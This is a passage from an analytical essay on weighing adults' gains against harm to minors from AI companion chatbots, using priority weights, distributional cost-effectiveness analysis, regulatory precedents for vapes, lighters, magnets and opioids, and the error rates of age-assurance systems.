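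American regulations for federally funded research turn these ideas into definite rules for studies on children. A study is allowed if its risk is minimal, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life or routine examinations. A study with greater risk must offer the child the prospect of a direct benefit that justifies the risk, and the balance of benefit and risk must be at least as good for the child as that of the available alternatives. Without that prospect, the risk may be only slightly more than minimal, and the study must be likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition. Anything beyond that needs special approval from the federal government. Normally a parent must give permission and the child must agree, and both parents must give permission if the study poses more than minimal risk with no prospect of direct benefit.

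By the invented figures, an ethics committee could not approve a trial of the app on minors, because it offers them no benefit and a 5% risk of a loss four times as large as losing a job is far more than minimal. Yet a company could release the same app to 100,000 minors without asking any committee, unless a law on chatbots prevented it. The difference is partly justified, because researchers expose children to risk for the sake of other people, whereas a company offers them something they want. But this justification holds only if the product is good for the children who use it.

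The answer would change if some minors gained. Suppose 30% of minors gained 0.5 points for a year, while 5% still lost 2, and nobody could tell in advance who would gain or lose. Each minor's expected gain would be 0.15 points and the expected loss 0.1, so the app would pass individualist risk-weighing done before the outcomes are known. A committee would still have to ask whether those minors could get the same benefit more safely, for example from a version that avoided emotional role-play or from a school counsellor.

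## Calculating the balance with weights for the worse off

An auditor who accepts Parfit's view that the worse off have stronger claims can build it into the total. Instead of adding up life satisfaction directly, the auditor first transforms each person's score with a function that rises more and more slowly, and then adds up the results. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines prioritarianism, the usual name for views of this kind, in just this way. A common choice of function comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson:

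v(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln x when γ = 1

Here x is a person's life satisfaction, and γ (gamma) sets how much priority the worse off get, with higher values giving them more. When γ is 0, the formula gives back x, so the total is the ordinary sum. A small gain for someone at 3.5 counts twice as much as the same gain for someone at 7 if γ is 1, four times as much if γ is 2, and eight times as much if γ is 3. Multipliers like these are called distributional weights.

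The formula also needs starting levels. Suppose the invented app's 900,000 adults start at 7 and rise to 7.1, while the 5,000 harmed minors start at 4 and fall to 2. With γ = 1, each adult gains ln 7.1 − ln 7, or about 0.0142, for a total gain of 12,766. Each harmed minor loses ln 4 − ln 2, or about 0.693, for a total loss of 3,466.

| γ | Adults' gains | Minors' losses | Result | Harmed minors needed to cancel the gains |
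|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 | Passes | 45,000 |
| 1 | 12,766 | 3,466 | Passes | About 18,400 |
| 2 | 1,811 | 1,250 | Passes | About 7,200 |
| 3 | 257 | 469 | Fails | About 2,700 |

Each row is in its own units, so the numbers can only be compared within a row. The balance favors allowing the app if the worse off get moderate priority (γ below about 2.4) and refusing it if they get strong priority (γ above that).

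### What else moves the answer

The share of minors harmed matters more as γ rises. With γ = 2, the app fails if it harms 7.2% of minors instead of 5%. Even if researchers could see directly who was harmed, they would need nearly 900 minors for an 80% chance of telling those two rates apart. No trial of a companion app has enrolled close to that many.

Starting levels matter at least as much. If the harmed minors began at 3 and fell to 1, the verdict would reverse at γ ≈ 1.6. If they began at 7, like the adults, it would reverse only if γ exceeded 10. The same is true if the minors began at 4 but the adults were lonely people who began at 3. An auditor should ask for the starting scores of the people who were harmed.

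The result also depends on where the wellbeing scale puts zero. Adler and Treich (2015) note in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* that Atkinson's formula requires a ratio scale, on which zero means no wellbeing at all and 6 is twice as good as 3. Life-satisfaction surveys weren't designed to meet this requirement. A life at 1 on the survey scale may be no better than no life, in which case the auditor should subtract 1 from every score. With γ = 2, the adults' gains then come to 2,459 and the minors' losses to 3,333, so the app fails at a value of γ where it had passed, although the people and the changes in their scores are the same.

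### Adding deaths

None of these figures includes a death. If a death at 15 means the loss of 65 years of life at 7 points a year, or 455 wellbeing-years, about 176 deaths would cancel the app's unweighted surplus of 80,000. If 100 teenagers died, the total would still be +34,500, and a company could truthfully announce a net benefit.

That calculation makes several assumptions:

- The teenager would have lived to 80, at 7 points throughout.
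- Being dead counts as 0 on the scale.
- A year of life in 2090 is worth as much as one now. Discounting at HM Treasury's 1.5% raises the threshold to about 275 deaths.
- Nobody else suffers, although parents and friends obviously do.
- The app caused the deaths, which is very hard to establish in a single case.

The assumption of 7 points is high, since a teenager whom an app drives to suicide was probably unhappy already. At 4 points, a death would count as a loss of 260 wellbeing-years and the threshold would rise to about 308. But that would make an unhappy child's death count for less, and analysts who value lives usually avoid such adjustments. In the 2023 version of Circular A-4, OMB told agencies to use average life expectancy when a rule saves the lives of disabled people, and to value children's health at least as highly as adults' unless there was compelling evidence against it.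 An auditor should likewise use one figure for everybody.

Giving priority to the worse off makes deaths count for much more if the auditor looks at whole lives. The Stanford entry defines prioritarianism in terms of lifetime wellbeing, whereas the table above treats each person's year in isolation. Suppose everyone lives to 80 unless the app kills them, the adults average 7, as do the teenagers who die, and the harmed minors average 4. About 77 deaths would cancel the surplus with γ = 1, and about 24 would with γ = 2, because someone who dies at 15 has had so little life. A single bad year matters less in a long life, so without any deaths the app would pass until γ reached about 3.9.

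### Income weights in the United States and Britain

The distributional weights that governments use are mostly for money. Since extra money does more for a poor household than for a rich one, officials may multiply each group's gains and losses by a weight that depends on its income. OMB's 2023 circular gave American agencies this formula:

weight = (group's median income / national median income)^(−1.4)

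HM Treasury's current Green Book uses the same formula with an exponent of 1.3 instead of 1.4. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.6 with the American exponent and 2.5 with the British one. A group with twice the median income gets about 0.4 with either.

OMB let agencies choose whether to use weights and whether to treat the weighted total as their main estimate, but required them to publish the conventional total and the net benefits for each group. This policy lasted a little over a year, until the White House restored the 2003 version, which doesn't mention weights. The weights remain in force in Britain, where officials who use them must show the weighted and unweighted estimates side by side. HM Treasury suggests testing a range of weights if the group's income is uncertain.

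Unlike γ, an income weight corrects for money buying less wellbeing as people get richer, so a utilitarian who gives the worse off no priority could accept it. It would also not reveal the harm in the invented app. If the harmed minors' families and the adult users all had median incomes, every weight would be 1 and the app would pass as easily as before.

Income weights could even make the analysis worse. If an auditor converted lost wellbeing into pounds at a flat £13,000 a point and then applied the Green Book weights, a miserable teenager from a family with twice the median income would count for less than half as much as one from a median-income family. American agencies use one value for a prevented death, typically $10 million to $12 million in 2022, whatever the person's income. OMB told them not to add income weights, because a uniform value already has income weighting built in.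 The flat £13,000 is also a uniform value, so the same reasoning applies to it.

### How health economists do it

Health economists have a closer equivalent of the priority-weighted total, called distributional cost-effectiveness analysis. An ordinary cost-effectiveness study estimates how much health a treatment adds for the money. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, 2015) describes a method in which analysts model how health would be spread across social groups under each option, then judge those distributions by both total health and unfair inequality. They also test how much the result depends on the value judgements and on the data. The paper uses the NHS bowel cancer screening programme as its example.

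Differences in benefit between groups often have little to do with the treatment itself. In their guide *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns*, Cookson, Mirelman and colleagues (2017) point out that who gains depends partly on people's risks, who takes up the treatment, and the quality of what they receive. They also introduce the "equity impact plane", a chart that shows whether an option improves total health, equity or both. The invented app would fall in the quarter where total health rises but equity worsens.

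To turn a distribution into one number, analysts often calculate its equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be just as good if everybody had it:

EDE = [Σ f × x^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ))

where f is the share of people at level x. This is the Atkinson formula converted back into points of life satisfaction, which makes it easier to read. If the app's other 95,000 minors are at 7, average life satisfaction among users rises from 6.985 to 7.065. With γ = 2, the equivalent rises by only 0.03 points. With γ = 3, it falls by 0.07 points, so the launch is as bad as taking 0.07 points from every user if they had all started at the same level.

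*The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment*, a recent American analysis of a weight-loss drug, notes that the United States has no established value of γ and that earlier literature suggests values from 0.5 to 3.0. The conclusion about whether the app has a net benefit reverses within that range.

Surveys of the public give much higher values. Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, asked Americans to choose between health programmes that favoured the richest or the poorest fifth of the population. They told respondents that the poorest could expect 58 healthy years and the richest 72. The median respondent weighted health gains to the poorest six to seven times as heavily as gains to the richest, which implies a value of 9.1. But fewer than half of the 965 people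 surveyed gave consistent answers. Among those who did, about a third preferred the programmes that favoured the rich, while 41% would have given up some of the poor's own gains to narrow the gap.

Putting γ = 9.1 into the companion app calculation would be a bad mistake. Respondents were comparing 58 with 72, a modest gap in relative terms. Between a teenager at 2 and an adult at 7, the same γ produces a weight of almost 90,000, which no respondent had in mind. If the auditor instead borrows the weight and counts each harmed minor's loss seven times, the losses come to 70,000 and the app passes. The same survey could therefore support either verdict. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* found a similar problem in health research, where one value of the parameter produced weights from 4.79 to 21.69 depending on how researchers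 measured health.

The published studies may also give too favourable a picture. Cookson, Griffin and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age*, discuss a review of 54 such studies, of which 78% found that a health programme improved equity and only 6% found that it worsened equity. They suspect that researchers mostly publish these analyses when the results are welcome. A company has an even stronger incentive to be selective about publishing its own breakdown by group.

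### How seldom regulators show who gains and who loses

American agencies have been told since 1993 to consider how the effects of their rules are distributed, but they mostly haven't. *Attention to Distribution in U.S. Regulatory Analyses*, by Robinson, Hammitt and Zeckhauser, examines 24 major environmental, health and safety rules that the government reviewed between October 2009 and September 2013. For three of them, all on air pollution, officials estimated how the health gains were divided across groups such as races or income levels. They didn't do this for the costs of any rule, so nobody could work out which groups gained on balance.

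The agency often simply stated that it did not expect the rule to harm the health of children, minorities or people on low incomes. Companies make similar statements about minors. In its 2023 circular, OMB said that such assurances were generally not enough and that agencies should describe the benefits and costs for each group.

In *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*, a later and larger study, Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026) found the same thing in 907 analyses of proposed policies in the United States, Britain and the European Union from 2016 to 2020. They identified only three that gave net benefits for any subgroup of the population. Five used distributional weights, all of them British, although HM Treasury had encouraged weights since 2003. The study left out public spending and tax, where British officials may use weights more often.

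Four of those five concerned energy subsidies or the minimum wage, where the main effect is to move money between people. The minimum wage analyses used weights wrongly. In 2020, officials weighted the workers' gains, which came to £2 billion, and set them against £1.7 billion of unweighted costs to businesses. Some of those costs might have fallen on poor customers or on workers who lost hours. Weighting only one side can tilt almost any result, which is why OMB told agencies to apply the same weights to benefits and costs.

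Robinson and colleagues suggest several reasons for the neglect, including missing data, limited staff time and worry about what the results would reveal. I expect all of these to apply to AI companies too, especially the last.

### What to report

A net-benefit claim should come with a table that has a row for each affected group, including people who don't use the product. The columns should give the number of people, their starting level, the typical change, the range of changes, and the group's total. Groups should be narrow enough to show the harm. OMB warned that if a rule affects only the poorest tenth, sorting people into quarters understates the effect, and that the problem is worse when a group contains both winners and losers. A row for "minors" in the invented app would have this problem.

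Below the table, the auditor should state what it would take to reverse the verdict. HM Treasury already requires such switching values for an official's preferred option. For the invented app they would look like this:

| Assumption | Value used | Verdict reverses at |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a harmed minor's loss, compared with an adult's gain | 1 | 9 |
| γ | 0 | 2.4 |
| Each adult's gain, if γ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
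| Each adult's gain, if γ = 2 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Deaths at 15, if γ = 0 | 0 | 176 |

The weight of 9 is the most useful figure for a reader who dislikes formulas. It doesn't depend on starting levels or on where the scale's zero lies, and anyone can judge whether a point lost by a teenager should count nine times as much as a point gained by an adult. The result is also sensitive to the size of the adults' gain. With γ = 2, the app no longer has a net benefit if that gain is 0.07 instead of 0.1, and few studies could distinguish the two.

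### Whether weights smuggle in values

The usual objection to weights is that they let analysts present their political preferences as arithmetic. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that analysts should tell decision-makers who gains and loses what, keep this separate from the benefit–cost total, and leave the weighing to politicians. The worry is reasonable, because an analyst who wanted to block the invented app could choose γ = 3 and most readers of the summary would not notice.

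But the conventional total is weighted too, because it counts a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. For that reason, OMB called the common description of such totals as "unweighted" inaccurate. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) goes further and argues that income weights treat everyone's welfare equally, since a weighted dollar represents the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. Adding up wellbeing-years with γ = 0 likewise applies a moral view, held by many thoughtful people, that a point matters equally at 2 and at 7.

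Publishing the reversal point answers much of the Mercatus objection, because the analyst then doesn't have to choose a weight. The auditor should also state the choices that remain, such as which groups to list and whether life satisfaction is the right measure.

Some economists raise a different objection, that regulators should maximise the total and leave fairness to taxes and cash payments, which can reach the poor at lower cost than a rule about air pollution or chatbots can. This argument is strong for income but much weaker for the 5,000 minors, because tax offices can't identify them and, as Robinson and colleagues note, money transfers can't easily deal with disadvantages that aren't about income.

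## Checking the judgement against vaping products, lighters, magnets and opioids

Regulators had to weigh benefits to adults against harm to children and bystanders long before companion apps existed. An auditor can learn from four American cases which evidence held up when challenged, though a past decision doesn't prove what is right.

| Product | Who gained | Who was hurt | What the law tells the regulator to weigh |
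|---|---|---|---|
| Flavoured vapes | Smokers who switched from cigarettes | Teenagers who took up nicotine | Risks and benefits to the whole population, users and non-users |
| Cigarette lighters | Adults who wanted a cheap flame | Small children who played with lighters, and others in the house | A rule's benefits against its costs to makers and consumers |
| Magnet sets | Adults who liked them as desk toys, and some teachers | Children who swallowed the magnets | The same as for lighters |
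| Prescription opioids | Patients in pain | Patients who became addicted, and other people who took the pills | Mainly benefits and risks to the patient |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles vapes and opioids under two different laws, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handled lighters and magnets under one.

### Flavoured vapes and the population as a whole

The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires a company to get the FDA's authorisation before selling a new tobacco product, and since 2016 the FDA has applied this to vapes. The FDA must refuse unless the company shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025) explains that the FDA must weigh the risks and benefits for "the population as a whole, including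 users and nonusers". It must consider how likely smokers are to stop and how likely other people are to start.

For sweet-flavoured vapes, the FDA chose a demanding baseline. A company had to show that its product helped smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured vape would, by enough to outweigh its appeal to teenagers. Without that baseline, the test could easily favour vapes, because the FDA (2026) attributes one in five American deaths to cigarettes, and more than 25 million Americans still smoke them.

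Some invented figures show how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose a tobacco-flavoured vape gets 100,000 smokers to switch and 10,000 teenagers to start, while a mango version would get 105,000 smokers to switch and 60,000 teenagers to start. Compared with no vape at all, the mango version has a net benefit unless a teenager who starts loses more than 1.75 times what a smoker who switches gains. Compared with the tobacco-flavoured vape, it adds 5,000 smokers who switch and 50,000 teenagers who start, so it does net harm if a teenager loses more than a tenth of what a smoker gains. The Act doesn't say how many smokers must quit to justify one teenager starting. The FDA could mostly avoid that question, because it found companies hadn't shown enough extra benefit to adults.

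The number of young people who reported using e-cigarettes fell from about 5 million in 2019 to 1.63 million, or 5.9% of students, in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court backs FDA in flavored e-cigarette denials* (2025). The FDA did not cause all of the fall, since Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in late 2019 and the pandemic then closed schools. The vast majority of students who vaped in 2024 used flavoured products. By January 2025 the FDA had authorised 30 tobacco-flavoured vapes, four menthol ones and no sweet ones, so many of these students were probably using products it had never authorised.

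In 2021 the FDA rejected applications from two makers of sweet vaping liquids, including one called "Iced Pineapple Express", without reading their plans for keeping the products away from teenagers. It explained that no such restrictions had worked so far. The companies went to court, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the FDA had changed its requirements after the companies applied.

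In April 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a unanimous Supreme Court mostly sided with the FDA. It found the refusals consistent enough with the agency's earlier guidance on scientific evidence and on comparison with tobacco flavours. It asked the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether ignoring the companies' marketing plans had been a harmless mistake. Justice Alito nevertheless thought the FDA had seemed to be "feeling its way toward a final stance", as Courthouse News reported. Justice Sotomayor disagreed and thought the agency had reasonably given companies some flexibility, according to *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* (Howe, 2025). The ruling addressed whether the FDA had treated applicants consistently and left open whether it had struck the right balance between smokers and teenagers.

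In May 2026 the FDA authorised its first vapes in flavours other than tobacco and menthol, made by the company Glas. Users must prove their age with a government ID and pair the device with a phone before it works. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* that smokers who tried Glas vapes in a three-month study were much more likely to give up cigarettes completely, but that the mango and blueberry flavours were not significantly better than a tobacco-flavoured vape. The FDA explained in a memo that Glas didn't need to prove any extra benefit to adults because the agency expected few teenagers to use the product.

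If the lock works, that reasoning fits the Act fairly well, because a flavour that attracts no teenagers needs little benefit to adults to justify it. But the Act also covers adult non-users, and a 25-year-old who has never smoked can unlock a mango vape. Health groups objected at once, including the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network in *FDA’s Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress in the Fight* (2026). Glas has to measure how well its youth protections work and report the results to the FDA, so there should eventually be some evidence. In August the agency also authorised a new Juul device with age verification, in tobacco and menthol, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says*.

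That month the Fifth Circuit ruled against the FDA again, on a question the Supreme Court had left open. It held that the FDA's repeated refusals of flavoured vapes amounted to a rule, which the agency should have put out for public comment (Law360, *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*). The decision overturned refusals covering more than 1.2 million products (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). The FDA may still be able to adopt the same standard through the proper procedure.

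### A stiffer switch on cigarette lighters

In the late 1980s, American children under 5 who were playing with lighters started fires that killed about 150 people a year and injured nearly 1,100. In 1993 the Consumer Product Safety Commission voted 3–0 to make most lighters child-resistant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1210.5 Findings* (2012) gives the commission's estimates. It expected the standard to add about 20 cents to the price of a lighter and cost consumers about $90 million a year, with benefits of $205 million to $270 million a year.

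The cost figures don't quite agree, because 20 cents on each of the 600 million disposable lighters sold a year comes to $120 million. Even that is well below the lowest estimate of the benefits. The CPSC also acknowledged that some adults would find the new lighters harder to use or go back to matches, and that some novelty designs would disappear, but it gave no separate figures for these losses.

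The lighter standard sets a test and leaves the design to manufacturers. Manufacturers give lighters without fuel to children aged 42 to 51 months, and at least 85% of the children must be unable to operate them. The CPSC also considered pass marks of 80% and 90%. The lower mark would have saved little money and given less protection, and many firms could not have met the higher one. The CPSC exempted expensive refillable lighters because including them would have raised the cost without preventing many fires.

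Almost every view of how to weigh gains against harms supports this rule. Its total benefits exceed its total harms, and no adult loses nearly as much by paying 20 cents more for a lighter with a stiff switch as a child loses by burning to death.

The CPSC also checked whether its judgement on lighters had been right. *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard for child resistant cigarette lighters* (Smith, Greene and Singh, 2002) used information from fire departments on the ages of children who had started fires with lighters. Under-fives started 71% of these fires in 1985–87 and 48% in 1997–99, so for each fire started by an older child, the number started by under-fives fell from about 2.4 to 0.9. After adjustment for changes in the number of children, the estimated reduction was 58%.

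Older children were a good comparison group because the standard wasn't aimed at them. Anything that reduced fires in both age groups equally, such as fewer smokers leaving lighters around, would not have affected the result. A lighter that a four-year-old can't light is probably too hard for some five-year-olds too, in which case the study understates the effect. Smith and colleagues estimated that the standard prevented about 100 deaths in 1998, the annual number the CPSC had predicted five years earlier.

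### Two attempts at a magnet rule

A rule on magnet sets was harder to justify, because adults could lose the product itself. A set typically contains 100 to 200 small magnetic balls, which people arrange into shapes. If a child swallows two, the balls can clamp the walls of the gut between them and kill the tissue. Making the magnets too weak to do this, or too large to swallow, would remove the danger, but much of their appeal was that they were both small and strong.

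In 2014 the CPSC limited the strength of any magnet small enough to swallow that was part of a set. It estimated that the rule would prevent about 900 injuries a year and save $28.6 million. The law requires such a rule to be reasonably necessary, to have benefits in reasonable relation to its costs, and to be the least burdensome one that works. A federal appeals court struck the rule down two years later.

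In *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Judge Ebel (2016), writing for the majority, objected that the CPSC's injury figures stopped in June 2012. By the next month, under pressure from the agency, ten of the thirteen leading distributors had agreed to stop selling magnet sets. Sales then fell from 2.7 million sets over about three years to fewer than 25,000 a year, and injuries fell too. The CPSC replied that the earlier period was the best guide to the market without its intervention. That was a defensible baseline, but the CPSC hadn't explained why the fall in injuries wouldn't last.

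The injury estimate was also vague, because it rested on 86 emergency-room reports, of which only nine definitely involved magnet sets and 77 "possibly" did. The true figure could have been anywhere from 90 to 900 injuries a year. Teachers and physicists had written in to say that they used the sets in their work, but the CPSC did not examine how common such uses were or whether other products could replace the sets.

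After the court struck the rule down, the number of children swallowing magnets rose sharply. The CPSC tried again in 2022 with a rule that covered more products but exempted magnets sold only to schools, researchers and professionals. This time it counted only injuries clearly linked to the products, more than 700 a year, at a cost to society of $51.8 million. It included injuries from unidentified magnets, which accounted for another $167.9 million, in a separate calculation of the highest possible benefit. It estimated that the rule would cost $2 million to $35 million, including buyers' lost enjoyment.

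The same appeals court upheld this rule. In *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Judge Moritz (2025) accepted the imperfect data because the CPSC had admitted the gaps and its conclusion held in every scenario it tried. The agency had asked for better figures on sales and consumers' enjoyment, but nobody had supplied any.

A careful auditor would calculate another switching value, the share of the harm the rule must prevent to break even. The $51.8 million is the cost of all the clearly linked injuries, and no rule prevents every injury. At the highest estimate of the costs, the rule would have to prevent about two thirds of that harm, or less if some of the injuries from unidentified magnets also count.

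### Opioids and people other than the patient

When the FDA assesses a medicine, it mainly asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for patients who take it as the label directs. For an opioid painkiller, that leaves out harm to the teenager who finds leftover pills in a parent's cupboard and the person who buys them on the street. More generally, according to *Drugs’ Other Adverse-Effects* (Konnoth), the FDA has broad discretion but does not systematically consider effects beyond the body of the person who takes the drug. *Drugs’ Other Side-Effects* (Konnoth, 2019) gives the example of a disputed claim that a drug that prevents HIV transmission has led people to use condoms less. If so, their partners would bear some of the risk.

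In 2017 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, published *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic*. The report recommended that the FDA weigh pain relief and the patient's own risks together with effects on the patient's household and community, pills that end up with other people, and users who move on to heroin.

The month before, the FDA had asked the maker of Opana ER, a strong painkiller, to withdraw it, and the company complied. The company had changed the pills to make them harder to crush and snort, and some people had started injecting them instead, which spread HIV and hepatitis C. In 2019 the FDA issued draft guidance that included wider public health effects in its assessments of opioids. But it seems never to have published a single balance of benefits and costs like the CPSC's for lighters, and there is no agreed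 rate for weighing one patient's relief against another person's overdose. Patients in severe pain have good reason to worry about how an agency would set that rate.

### What carries over to chatbots

The FDA's test for flavours suits companion chatbots quite well if we treat a warm personality as the flavour. A warm companion would then have to leave adults better off than a plain one, by enough to justify any extra appeal to teenagers. Kirk and colleagues' trial compared the two in adults and found no gain in emotional health from a month of warmth. De Freitas and colleagues' caring chatbot relieved loneliness better than a formal one, but only over 15 minutes, and the FDA wanted vape makers to show a change in behaviour over time. By that standard, the evidence so far would not be enough for a warm companion. That would be harsh on people who simply enjoy the warmth, because the vaping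 test doesn't count enjoyment.

People who want to restrict chatbots can learn from the CPSC's first magnet rule, which relied on injuries that "possibly" involved magnets. A rule based on injuries that "possibly" involved a chatbot would have the same weakness. A rule based on OpenAI's figures on users in crisis would be even weaker, because those figures don't link anyone's distress to ChatGPT. AI companies have less excuse for vague data than emergency-room staff, because they have records of the conversations.

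Magnets also give reason to doubt that age labels protect children. Industry standards already limited magnets in toys for under-14s, but children swallowed magnets meant for older people, often when the magnets were no longer with their packaging and warnings. A line in a chatbot's terms saying users must be 18 is about as easy to miss as those warnings.

These laws differ most in who loses when the evidence is poor. The company loses under the Tobacco Control Act, as the makers of sweet vaping liquids did in 2021, while the regulator loses under the consumer safety law, as the CPSC did in 2016. There are hardly any outcome data on minors and companion chatbots, so a case under either law could be decided before anyone had weighed the benefits. Most chatbots need no approval before they go on sale in the United States, so critics are in roughly the CPSC's position and have to document harm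 after it has happened.

Requiring approval before sale also harms some people, such as smokers who might have switched to vaping sooner. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports complaints from cigarette makers' subsidiaries that slow reviews delay their products for years while illegal Chinese ones flood the market. The companies have an interest in saying so, but the point about illegal products fits the figures on students. The United States also now lets some vapes onto the market without full authorisation, and Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* covers a separate lawsuit over that policy. A teenager turned away by one companion app can open another more quickly than they could buy a vape.

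Software also changes too fast for these procedures. The FDA refused the sweet vaping liquids in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and the Supreme Court didn't rule on the refusal until 2025. The magnet dispute lasted from 2012 to 2025. A companion app may get a new model every few months, so an approval granted in January might no longer describe the product by summer.

The lighter standard works better for products that change because it sets a fixed test instead of approving particular lighters. Manufacturers have to certify that whatever they sell passes the test, and keep the records. An AI company could likewise rerun a fixed set of tests with every update, but it would be hard to find tests as informative as the lighter test, which shows directly whether a four-year-old can get a flame. A test conversation shows only what a chatbot writes, and the harm may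 take months to appear.

Harm from a chatbot is also harder to attribute. A surgeon can find a magnet, and a fire investigator can often find the lighter. A doctor treating a teenage boy for self-harm may never learn that he used a chatbot, and if she does, she can't tell whether it made him unhappy or he turned to it because he was already unhappy.

Smith and colleagues' method avoids some of this difficulty. If a company closed its companion to under-18s on a known date, researchers could compare the change in self-harm among 16- and 17-year-olds with the change among 18- and 19-year-olds, without having to decide what caused any single case. However, lighters caused nearly every fire in the lighter study, while self-harm has many causes. Even a serious effect among one app's users might be too small to see in national figures.

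The opioid case is the best guide when the people harmed never use the product. In practice, the FDA has worried that non-users of vapes might start using them. A regulator who asked only who might take up Grok would have missed the women whose photographs it altered. The National Academies asked about households, communities and what happens to opioid pills after they leave the patient. Asking the same questions about Grok's pictures would have been more useful.

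## Separating the groups with age checks and restricted versions

The FDA authorised fruit-flavoured vapes only after a company fitted them with an age lock. A working age check would similarly change the argument about a companion app, because it would let adults keep their gains without exposing minors to harm.

Suppose an age check on the invented app stops 90% of the minors but wrongly restricts 5% of the adults. It lets in 10,000 minors and shuts out 45,000 adults. The table gives the results in wellbeing-years.

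| Version of the app | Adults' gain | Minors' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 90,000 | 10,000 | +80,000 |
| With the check, if 10% of the vulnerable minors get through | 85,500 | 1,000 | +84,500 |
| With the check, if 50% of them get through | 85,500 | 5,000 | +80,500 |
| With a perfect check | 90,000 | 0 | +90,000 |

With the age check, adults would keep 85,500 of their 90,000 gain, so the company can no longer use the full 90,000 to defend open access. Letting everyone in adds only 4,500 for adults and causes an extra loss of 5,000 to 9,000 among minors, so even someone who simply adds up gains and losses should now prefer the check.

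The 50% row is probably more realistic, because teenagers who depend on the app have the most reason to lie about their age or use a sibling's face to pass the check. In that case, the app would harm 25% of the minors still using it, compared with 5% before.

The check raises the total whenever

a < (1 − v) / 9

where a is the share of adults it wrongly restricts and v is the share of the vulnerable minors who get through. The 9 is the adults' total gain divided by the minors' total loss. If half of the vulnerable minors get through, the check can restrict up to 5.6% of adults before the open app has the better total. If only a tenth do, it can restrict up to 10%.

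Companies can also give people who fail the check a restricted version instead of no access. If that version gave each of the 45,000 adults who fail 0.06 points and neither helped nor harmed the minors, the net benefit would rise from +84,500 to +87,200 points.

### How age checks work and how often they fail

Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. The most direct method is a document check, in which a company or its contractor reads the date of birth on a passport or driving licence and may compare the photo with a selfie. This works well for people who have documents and don't mind showing them.

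An app store can instead tell each app which age band an account belongs to, so people don't have to prove their age to every app. This signal is only as accurate as the date of birth somebody typed in when setting up the device, and a child using a parent's tablet will look like an adult.

Face estimation needs no documents, but *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates the reliability of age estimation as low to medium and finds it poorest for teenagers and young adults. In bad cases, a 17-year-old might be estimated as over 20, or as 13 or 14. To illustrate the effect of errors this large, suppose the estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of three years.

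| Real age | Passes as an adult if the estimate must be 18 or more | Passes if the estimate must be 21 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9% | 1% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% |
| 20 | 75% | 37% |
| 25 | 99% | 91% |

Raising the age threshold to 21 stops most 17-year-olds but also turns away most 20-year-olds. A single error rate for minors would hide the difference in error rates between 14-year-olds and 17-year-olds, so an auditor should ask for error rates for each year of age.

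A user's voice is another clue to their age. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) tested AI models on children's speech, with 756 attempts per model in the largest test. Google's Gemini wrongly judged the speaker to be over 18 in 5.9% of its usable answers and Nvidia's Nemotron did so in 9.3%, though Nemotron's rate reached 22.5% in a smaller test. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no usable answers, so a product using it would have an error rate of 0% if it treated those speakers as children and 100% if it treated them as adults. Someone checking a company's figures therefore needs to know what the product does when the age check fails.

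According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company predicts age from signals that include the age of the account, the times of day a person is active, usage patterns and the person's stated age, and it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system took 12% of minors for adults, and The Decoder and Sherwood News repeated the figure. It dates from before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, so the system may have improved.

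There seems to be no public figure for the opposite error, treating adults as minors, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults did get stuck in the teen version. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, of whom roughly 100 million are minors, the same proportion as in the invented app. If the system misjudged 5% of adults, it would put about 45 million of them in the teen version, and adults would make up about a third of that version's users.

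### What companies have done, and whether it worked

*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025, less than four weeks after the announcement. Character.AI first limited their chats to two hours a day, then gradually reduced the limit to zero. *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (YPulse) describes the replacement, "Stories", in which teenagers choose characters and make choices as a structured plot unfolds.

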